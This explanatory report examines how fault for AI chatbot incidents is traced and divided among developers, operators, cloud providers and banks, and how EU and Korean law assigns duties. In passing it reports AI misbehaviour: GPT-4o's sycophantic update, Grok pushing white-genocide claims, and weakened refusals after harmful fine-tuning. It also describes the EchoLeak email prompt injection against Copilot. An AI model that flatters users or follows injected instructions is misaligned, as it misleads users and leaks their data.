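The main danger of a public test is that the government writing it also decides what counts as harm, and may include criticism of itself. In the Kazakh and Russian study, YandexGPT gave far fewer unsafe answers to region-specific questions in Russian than the other models did. It often replied to risky questions with "I don't know" or told the user to search the internet. That is a good response to a request for instructions on forging documents, but when the question is about a disputed election, it may only mean that the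 model avoids subjects the authorities dislike. A public body that tests for fraud and self-harm is therefore easier to trust than one that tests for political neutrality, unless independent researchers can inspect its questions.

Each party should do the part of the testing that the others can't do well. The developer should test the base model in every language it advertises, using attacks written in that language. The partner should test the finished product, because nobody else has it before launch. A public body, or a group of universities and companies like the one behind *AssurAI*, should write the shared test questions and set the grading rules, so that the partner isn't grading its own product by its own standards. If only one of these is possible, the partner's test is the most useful to the product's users, provided that someone else wrote most of it.

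The hypothetical operator could start with a few hundred questions from a shared test and add the 50 most recent fake messages supplied by the bank's fraud team. It would test its chatbot with them in the local language and in whatever mix of languages its subscribers use, first with the filters on and then with them off. Native speakers would sort the replies into harmful answers, proper refusals, needless refusals and nonsense. The operator could correct some failures itself by changing the system prompt or a filter. It would need to send the rest to the model's developer, along with the prompts that caused them.

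## Tracing an incident to the party that caused it

Even careful testing misses some failures. Suppose a customer of the hypothetical bank pastes a text message about a frozen account into the chatbot and asks whether it is genuine. The chatbot says it is, so she follows the link and loses her savings. The bank, the operator, the cloud provider and the model developer each supplied part of the system, and each can blame a part that another supplied. CoSAI warns that when nobody has a clear duty to respond, companies fall into a "finger-pointing cycle" and the response stalls.

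### Three questions about responsibility

Someone who asks which company was responsible could be asking what caused the harm, who could have prevented it, or who must answer for it. Each question may lead to a different company. The chatbot might have relied on a help page written before the bank stopped sending links by text. The operator could have prevented the loss by having the chatbot refer every such question to the bank's fraud line. The customer will probably demand her money back from the bank, the only company she has knowingly dealt with.

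*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws similar distinctions between causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. In its framework, a cause must be a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient to produce the harm, which lawyers call the NESS test. It need not be the only cause or the most important one.

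Suppose the chatbot's document store held two copies of the old help page, and either would have produced the wrong answer. Under a simpler test, a factor is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Neither copy meets that test, because if one had been deleted, the other would still have produced the wrong answer. Under the NESS test both copies are causes, because each was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm without the other copy.

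On prevention, Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and compatible with the party's other duties. The bank could reasonably have a duty to correct its own help pages, but the model developer could not, because it may not know that the pages exist. Problems can also arise before anyone neglects a duty. *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI, mentions duties that nobody has, that two parties both have, or that nobody communicated.

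Researchers disagree about whether a party can be responsible for a harm it didn't help cause. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability. But *What's my role?* recognises vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for another without having contributed to the harm, as an employer may for an employee. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) also accepts that some forms of moral responsibility come from social norms and don't always involve causation. Contracts can also separate responsibility from causation. Under Anthropic's indemnity, an operator may have to pay for a harm that a better-trained refusal would have stopped.

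### The evidence and who holds it

An investigator needs records from several companies to work out the cause of an incident. The table covers the case where the operator uses a fine-tuned model on a cloud provider's managed service.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether an update changed the answers | Cloud provider knows which version it ran; developer knows what changed |
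| Fine-tuned weights | Whether further training changed the answers | Cloud provider stores the weights; operator has the training examples |
| System prompt | The chatbot's instructions at the time | Operator |
| Filter settings | Whether a filter checked the answer, and how strictly | Operator has the settings; cloud provider has the classifier |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the false information came from a document | Operator, or the bank if it maintains the documents |
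| User account | Whose login sent the request | Bank for its customers; operator for its subscribers |
| Logs of prompts and answers | What the user asked and what the chatbot answered | Operator, if it turned logging on; sometimes the cloud provider or developer, for a limited time |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that every incident report give the exact version of the model and system, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. Developers and deployers should keep complete logs and a record of every change, and give investigators the sensitive parts on request. The paper suggests keeping logs longer when a system helps people make financial decisions, which could include deciding whether to trust a message from a bank.

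AWS's *Resource Hijacking* explains that the company's CloudTrail service records each call to a model on Amazon Bedrock, and that customers can look back over the last 90 days. To capture prompts and answers, they must configure a separate log. Without that log, an operator could show that someone sent a request at 10:42 but not what the person asked.

A repair can also destroy evidence. The operator will want to rewrite its system prompt as soon as it hears about the customer's loss. If it doesn't first save the old prompt, the filter settings and the documents, nobody can rebuild the chatbot she used.

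CoSAI's guidance is least clear about who is accountable for the documents. For a product built on a managed platform, it marks accountability as "shared", despite its own rule that only one party should be accountable. For a finished application, it makes the application's developer accountable. The bank receives a finished application, so by that rule the operator would be accountable for the old help page even if the bank had written it. But CoSAI also expects whoever supplies data to check its quality.

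### Replay testing

With this evidence, an investigator can rebuild the chatbot and send it the customer's question again. One replay proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer 14% of the time, ten replays have a 22% chance of producing no harmful answers.

A basic replay test has four steps.

1. Rebuild the chatbot as it was during the incident and replay the conversation many times to measure how often it gives a harmful answer.
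2. Change one component, for example by restoring last month's system prompt, and keep everything else the same.
3. Replay the conversation the same number of times and compare the rates.
4. Put the component back and repeat the test with another one.

If restoring the old prompt cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%, the new prompt is very probably a cause. Some real incidents seem to have come from one component. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, xAI attributed this to a change in Grok's system prompt.

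The operator can change its own prompt, documents and filter settings, but it needs the developer or cloud provider to restore an earlier model or classifier. If the developer has retired the model, an exact replay of the incident may be impossible. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers give investigators secure access to the model, for example on the developer's premises.

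If the model's written reasoning was logged, it can help an investigator decide which component to test first. It is weaker evidence than a replay because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

### When two changes interact

Changing one component at a time can mislead an investigator when two changes interact. Suppose the operator fine-tuned its model on old customer-service conversations, and the bank later connected a store of local documents that included the outdated help page. The investigator builds four versions of the chatbot and measures how often each gives a harmful answer.

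| | Without the document store | With the document store |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 6% | 14% |

The two changes together raised the rate by 12 percentage points, from 2% to 14%. Fine-tuning alone added 4 points and the document store alone added 2, which leaves 6 points unexplained.

Working backwards from the finished chatbot doesn't solve the problem. Removing only the fine-tuning lowers the rate by 10 points, and removing only the document store lowers it by 8. The total of 18 points exceeds the entire rise because both figures include the same 6 points.

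Those 6 points come from the interaction between the two changes. Given the old help page, the original model might still advise the customer to call the bank. Fine-tuning might teach the model to give quick, confident answers, but these do less damage without an outdated page to rely on. With both changes, the chatbot confidently repeats the page's outdated information.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the whole rise between the changes. It adds the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one contributes.

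| Order | Added by fine-tuning | Added by the document store |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning first | 6 − 2 = 4 points | 14 − 6 = 8 points |
| Document store first | 14 − 4 = 10 points | 4 − 2 = 2 points |
| Average (Shapley share) | 7 points | 5 points |

The shares add up to the full 12 points. With two changes, each is assigned the effect it has alone plus half of the interaction, so fine-tuning gets 4 + 3 = 7 points and the document store gets 2 + 3 = 5. The calculation excludes the original 2%, which might come from the developer's model or from the operator's system prompt. Finding its source would need a separate test.

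The accuracy of these shares depends on how many times each version is replayed. With 100 independent replays of each version, each share would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points. With 1,000, the margin would fall to about 1.5 points, barely small enough to distinguish a share of 7 points from one of 5. Each extra component doubles the number of versions to test, so seven components would require 128. In practice, an investigator would use the record of changes to pick the two or three most likely causes to test.

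In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI wrote that the changes had "looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to the problem in combination. It could not be certain of the cause, even with access to its own training records. In a regional deployment, several companies would have to share their records to reach even a tentative explanation.

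### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

The replays measure only what the components did, so these results don't mean that the operator is 58% to blame and the bank 42%. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports general agreement that moral responsibility also depends on intention and knowledge.

Suppose the operator had warned the bank in writing not to connect any documents without a new safety test, and the bank had ignored the warning. Most people would blame the bank more, even though its change has the smaller causal share. If the operator had instead concealed the fine-tuning from the bank, most of the blame would shift to the operator. The four rates and the Shapley shares would be the same in both cases.

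The Shapley value also does not depend on which change came first. The bank connected its documents last, so it could have tested them with the fine-tuned model, while the operator could not have tested a document store that did not yet exist. However, the bank may have lacked access to the controls needed for this test, or may have assumed that the operator would run it. If neither contract assigned anyone to test the combination, both companies share the blame for that omission.

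A company can be at fault without having changed anything. Suppose the cloud provider had promised a filter that would have blocked these answers but never switched it on. The calculation would still give the provider no share, because the investigator tested only the fine-tuning and the documents. Replaying the incident with the filter working would show that its absence mattered. Treating the missing filter as a third component would give it a share and probably change the other two shares.

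Splitting the interaction equally is also only a convention. Porter and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether something was a cause, without ranking causes by importance. For someone repairing the chatbot, the four original rates are more useful than the shares. Disconnecting the documents would lower the rate to 6%, and undoing the fine-tuning would lower it to 4%. Correcting the old help page might take less work than either, and the investigator could test that too.

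### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt booked two flights. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy.

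Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

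The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the mistake and found that it should have taken more care. It did not examine the technical cause, because Air Canada gave it no information about the nature of the chatbot. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The tribunal also did not consider whether another company had supplied the chatbot. If one had, Air Canada could have tried to recover the money from that supplier separately, without delaying Moffatt's claim.

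Missing evidence hurt Air Canada's case. Its contract defence failed because it did not produce the terms it relied on. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted the figure an agent had given Moffatt by phone. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The hypothetical operator could be in a similar position if it kept no log and a customer took a screenshot. A small-claims decision from one Canadian province does not bind courts in other countries, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply naturally to an operator that puts its own name on a chatbot.

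### Stolen access to Azure OpenAI

The user account recorded in a log may not belong to the person who caused the incident. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in US federal court over the misuse of AI services, including its Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network found customers' login credentials exposed in public sources. They used these to enter the accounts, altered what the AI services could do and resold the access to people who made harmful images.

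The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft announced that it had named four of the defendants. A preliminary injunction is not a ruling on whether Microsoft's allegations are true.

According to Microsoft, the network and its buyers caused the harm and should be held responsible. The customers could have made their credentials harder to steal, and stronger safeguards from Microsoft might have stopped some of the images. An investigator who looked only at the account names would have blamed the customers rather than the network.

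AWS warns that the same kind of theft can happen on Bedrock, where the account holder is responsible for the charges. Thieves seldom turn on the log that records prompts. If someone stole the hypothetical operator's credentials, the operator might receive a bill and an abuse report but have no record of the thieves' prompts. Before replaying anything, the operator could compare AWS's list of model calls with the chatbot's own records. Calls that appear only in AWS's list would suggest stolen credentials.

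### Resellers that may supply a different model

An investigator may also have to check whether the model involved was the one the partner paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines unofficial resellers that get around developers' country restrictions and do not disclose how they access the models they sell. It identifies 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

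The researchers tested eight models on each of three services. They used fingerprinting, which involves sending a service a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most closely resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. In another three, the advertised model was the closest match, but the answers differed substantially from the official ones. On two of the services, the answers from the supposed GPT-5 most resembled those of a small open model, GLM-4-9B.

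To check the method, the researchers set up six services of their own, three of which secretly supplied a different model. Fingerprinting gave the right result 96% of the time. It wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions, so errors at these rates are unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches.

In four cases the answers resembled a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, so not every mismatch looks like an attempt to save money. A matching fingerprint also doesn't guarantee quality. When the researchers asked for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three services appeared to supply the right model, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service.

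Zhang and colleagues distinguish between finding that a model behaves differently and finding that it is a different model. Poor performance alone does not identify the model or the cause. A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution, but it does not prove which model was running or that the seller intended to deceive.

Safety tests run through these resellers can also mislead. Under one jailbreak attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score (lower is safer) of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the three resellers. A partner that tested the model through a reseller and later moved to Google's service could find it easier to jailbreak than expected. A partner that moved from Google to a reseller could blame Google for an answer that another company's model had written. If the reseller was anonymous and had closed, the partner might have nobody to claim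 against.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Regulators have less need to divide fault when related companies control both the model and the product. In January 2026, people were using Grok on the social network X to make sexual images of real people without their consent, including images of children. Elon Musk's businesses included both the chatbot and the platform, according to Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. These users did not get access to Grok through a reseller or regional partner.

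Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026). Bernama (2026) reports that the regulator found X Corp.'s response insufficient to prevent harm and ensure legal compliance. The regulator announced on 11 January that it was blocking Grok. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) quotes the regulator as calling the block "preventive and proportionate" while legal processes continued.

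Indonesia blocked Grok the same weekend. Its communications minister called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity, according to DW. VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X* reports that the ministry's initial investigation had found that Grok lacked explicit and adequate measures to stop people making pornographic content from photographs.

Both governments could act without establishing whether the model, an image filter or a setting on X had failed, because they could demand safeguards from the companies that controlled all three. Malaysia had lifted its restriction by 23 January. Indonesia later restored access on conditions, after X Corp. sent the ministry a written list of planned measures. Alexander Sabar, the ministry official responsible for supervising online services, called the commitment "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision".

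The case would have been more complicated if a regional partner, such as a Malaysian operator, had offered Grok's image generator in its own app. The regulator could have ordered the operator to filter requests, but only xAI could have retrained the model.

### Why public findings seldom divide fault

None of these cases produced a public finding that divided fault between a model developer and a regional partner. Such findings are likely to be rare because a customer usually doesn't need one. She can claim against the company that served her, and that company can settle with its suppliers privately or take them to arbitration, which is often confidential. The amounts may also be too small to justify a technical investigation. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, far less than thousands of replays and several companies' lawyers would have cost.

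Ezell and colleagues explain that two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw on news articles and lack the logs and system details needed to identify causes. They can record that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without showing whether the model, the system prompt or a document was at fault.

Companies disclose little about incidents, even when the technical facts interest other developers. In 2025 researchers discovered EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories describe only the attack, not why the model followed the instructions or exactly how Copilot's defences failed. Ezell and colleagues could list likely contributing factors but not determine how much each mattered.

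Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information, since logs contain customers' private messages. But a developer or operator may also fear that an honest report would drive away customers or help someone sue it. Redacting the logs would protect privacy but would not remove the incentive to stay silent.

An operator could make an incident easier to trace by agreeing on access to evidence before anything goes wrong. CoSAI recommends that buyers obtain documents such as red-team results from the model provider, and security audits and incident response commitments from the cloud provider. These documents predate the incident, so they can't show what happened to a particular customer. The operator would also need contracts that require its suppliers to preserve the relevant records, keep the old model available for a time and help with replay tests.

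## What the law assigns to each party

A contract can require the operator's suppliers to preserve evidence, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The bank customer who lost her savings has no contract with the cloud provider or the model developer. Legislation can give those companies duties to her and to regulators that their contracts with each other cannot remove. The European Union has the most detailed rules of this kind. South Korea and China also distinguish companies that develop models from those that build services on them, while US law does so only in some areas.

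### Roles in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems, the products that people use. According to CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from a Brussels research centre, lawmakers originally built the Act around systems and made their providers mainly accountable. They added the rules for models partway through the legislative process, after ChatGPT appeared.

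Five definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* cover most of the companies in a regional chain.

- A *provider* develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge.
- A *downstream provider* is the provider of a system that contains an AI model, whether its own or another company's.
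- A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.
- An *importer* is based in the EU and puts a system on the EU market that carries the name of a company from outside it.
- A *distributor* makes a system available in the EU without being its provider or importer.

If the hypothetical operator's country were in the EU, the operator would be the chatbot's provider, because it sells the chatbot under its own name. It would also be a downstream provider, because the chatbot runs on another company's model. The developer would be the model's provider and, if based outside the EU, would normally need an authorised representative there. The bank would be a deployer, and its customers would have no duties because they use the chatbot for personal purposes.

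The bank's role could change if it put its own name on the chatbot. A company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, so a bank that commissioned a chatbot called "Ask the Bank" might count as one. The bank's role is less clear if it only changes the logo on the operator's standard product.

The cloud provider does not clearly fit any role in this list. Importers and distributors supply systems, so a company that only resells access to a model seems to be neither. A telecom operator that bundles a chatbot subscription with a phone plan is closer to a distributor, but distributors have specific duties only for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

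### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the Act's duties. Lawmakers acted because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and many countries had not set up the authorities needed to apply them.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Definitions and the original list of banned practices | Since 2 February 2025 |
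| Duties of model providers | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency of chatbots and generated content | Since 2 August 2026; systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
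| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027 |

In December 2026, the operator's main duties under the Act therefore concern transparency. It must design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and mark generated text so that machines can detect it. The operator and the bank must also take steps to support AI literacy among their staff. None of these duties requires the operator to test the chatbot in the local language or check whether it recognises a fraudulent text message.

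The new ban on sexual images gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such images. A provider also breaks it by selling a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images.

An EU operator that put a developer's image generator into its own app would be the provider of that system, so the operator would have to put safeguards in place. The European Union lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. The operator can add a filter, but usually only the developer can retrain the model to refuse.

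Supervision also depends on who developed the model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive authority over most systems developed by the same company or group as their model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's own ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise the operator's chatbot and the Commission would supervise the model it runs on. If nobody knew whether the model or the operator's filter had caused an incident, the two regulators would have to share their evidence, and so would the companies.

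### What developers must tell downstream companies

Article 53 of the Act requires model providers to give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, this documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that providers must supply it proactively. The documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, technical specifications, integration instructions and training data sources.

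The developer's own evaluation results are in a separate set of documents, which it must give to the AI Office and national authorities on request. An operator could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without knowing how often jailbreaks succeed in its language. The Act doesn't clearly entitle operators to that figure, so an operator that wants it should ask for it in the contract.

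A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and other technical information, does not have to supply either set of documents. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models that could affect the EU market on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A partner that runs a smaller open model on its own machines controls every safeguard but has the weakest legal right to information about the model.

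The developer normally keeps the model provider's duties when another company builds the model into a product. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes an exception for developers that explicitly exclude the EU market. A company that ignored this exclusion could take on the provider's duties without any of the records needed to fulfil them.

### The one-third compute test

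The Act doesn't specify who is responsible when one company fine-tunes another's general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025. Under them, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original:

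modification compute > original training compute ÷ 3

If the modifier cannot determine the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold of one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for other models, according to LexBlog.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose the operator fine-tunes an open model that has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

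The operator has 5,000 customer-service conversations of about 1,000 tokens each. Training on them three times processes 15 million tokens and takes 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one millionth of the original training compute. The table compares this with larger projects on the same model.

| Change to the model | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 conversations | 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0001% |
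| Further training on a large collection of local text | 10 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.07% |
| Further training on a very large multilingual collection | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 3.3% |
| Threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33.3% |

Because the model stays the same size, the test is effectively whether the partner trained on a third as many tokens as the developer. A language with little text online may not have 5 trillion tokens in total. If the operator didn't know the original compute and used the lower fixed threshold, it would reach it at about 694 billion tokens, still far more than its conversations contain.

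The result is the same for a closed model. Even if it had a trillion parameters, fine-tuning it on these conversations would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/37,000 of the fixed threshold for a model with systemic risk. If KT had offered SOTA K in Europe, its Korean fine-tuning would almost certainly have fallen far below the threshold too.

The developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model, whatever its size. Fine-tuning by another company on the developer's behalf doesn't either, according to a second summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). OpenAI would therefore remain responsible for the whole model if it adapted ChatGPT for an EU country itself. If a partner made the same changes on its own behalf, the developer would be responsible for the original model and the partner only for its system, so neither would clearly have a model provider's duties for the changes.

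Even a partner that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission. The Commission says most companies can therefore build on existing models without heavy regulation. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

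The compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification affects safety or improves the model's abilities. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied for improving a finished model helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

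The test spares thousands of small companies from duties they could not fulfil, such as documenting how someone else trained a model. But it was designed to identify companies that have effectively made a new model, and it gives regulators almost no help in finding companies that have made an existing model less safe.

### When a partner becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Article 25 sets out when another company takes over the duties of a high-risk system's provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the company:

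- puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system, though a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The operator's fraud chatbot is probably not high-risk, since it only advises customers. If the bank began using it to decide who qualified for a loan, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system. The amount of computing power used would not matter, because the bank could make this change by rewriting the system prompt.

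The operator would then stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to help the bank. Under the 2026 amendments, this means supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving the bank targeted access for testing. The operator can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Many operators will probably include this statement in their standard terms.

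Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies its model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the system's provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models, even those with open weights. Read literally, the article would require Orange to have an agreement with OpenAI to build a high-risk system on gpt-oss, even though Orange can download the model without contacting OpenAI.

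The 2026 amendments made it possible to fine companies that fail to cooperate or to sign such an agreement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

Article 25 will take effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that launches a credit-scoring chatbot in November 2027 could therefore avoid these rules for years if it doesn't significantly change the design.

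### Who must report an incident

The provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider up to 15 days after it, or where applicable the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement affecting people in several EU countries. A provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

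The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For example, an operator covered by this rule could not rewrite its system prompt after a customer's loss without informing the authorities first.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty took effect. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably covers no systems at present.

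Developers of models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 did not cover that duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The developer may never hear about an incident in the operator's chatbot, because the Act does not clearly require the provider of an ordinary system to tell the developer. The definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but it is unclear whether a pensioner's stolen savings would qualify.

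### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets rules for companies and lets regulators fine them. Injured people can seek compensation under other laws. One of these, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale by then remain under the 1985 directive. EU countries must write the new rules into national law, so some details will vary.

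The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use through the cloud. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Several companies can be liable for the same defect:

- The manufacturer of the finished product is liable. For the chatbot, this would be the operator.
- The manufacturer of a defective component is liable if the component made the product defective and went into it with the product manufacturer's consent. A model could be such a component.
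- If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product may be.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, is treated as its manufacturer.

If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then try to recover part of it from the others. No contract can limit or exclude liability towards the injured person. The operator's indemnity to Anthropic could still determine which company ultimately pays, but it couldn't prevent the injured person from suing Anthropic.

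Under the directive, whether a modification is substantial depends mainly on product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Fine-tuning that used a millionth of the original compute could meet this test if it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

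The company that made the change can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product that the change did not affect. This would be hard to show for a neural network, because fine-tuning may alter all of its weights. A modification that the original manufacturer authorises counts as within that manufacturer's control, so a developer that sells a fine-tuning service might remain liable for the results. Courts have yet to decide how these rules apply to AI models.

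The directive could also help injured people who lack evidence. If the injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. An operator that had switched off its logs might have little evidence to use in its defence.

However, the directive would not help the bank customer recover her savings, because it excludes purely financial losses, the main harm from bank fraud. She would have to rely on the bank's contract, consumer law, payment law or national rules on negligence. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. If the same chatbot had told her to take a dangerous dose of medicine and she had become ill, she could claim under the directive.

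### Korea's two kinds of AI business

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers two kinds of AI business. Developers make and supply AI, while AI-using businesses offer products or services built on AI that developers supply. KT is a developer when it supplies its own Mi:dm models. It looks more like an AI-using business when it offers a service based on OpenAI's unmodified model. SOTA K is harder to classify because KT helped change the model, and the Act has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test.

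Many duties apply to both kinds of business. Both must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and label what it generates. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, such as AI used in healthcare or loan decisions, must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet the government's other criteria are subject to further safety duties, which in practice apply to the largest developers.

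The Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users or the Korean market. Large companies without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative. Under the government's decree, these include companies with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. The representative deals with the authorities on safety reports and other duties, and any violations by the representative count as the foreign company's own. This gives the regulator someone to contact in Korea even if the developer sells only through a partner.

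The penalties are small compared with the EU's. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for failures such as not telling users about generative AI or not appointing a representative. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so companies have faced little risk of them in 2026.

### China's filing and registration procedures

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices run two procedures.

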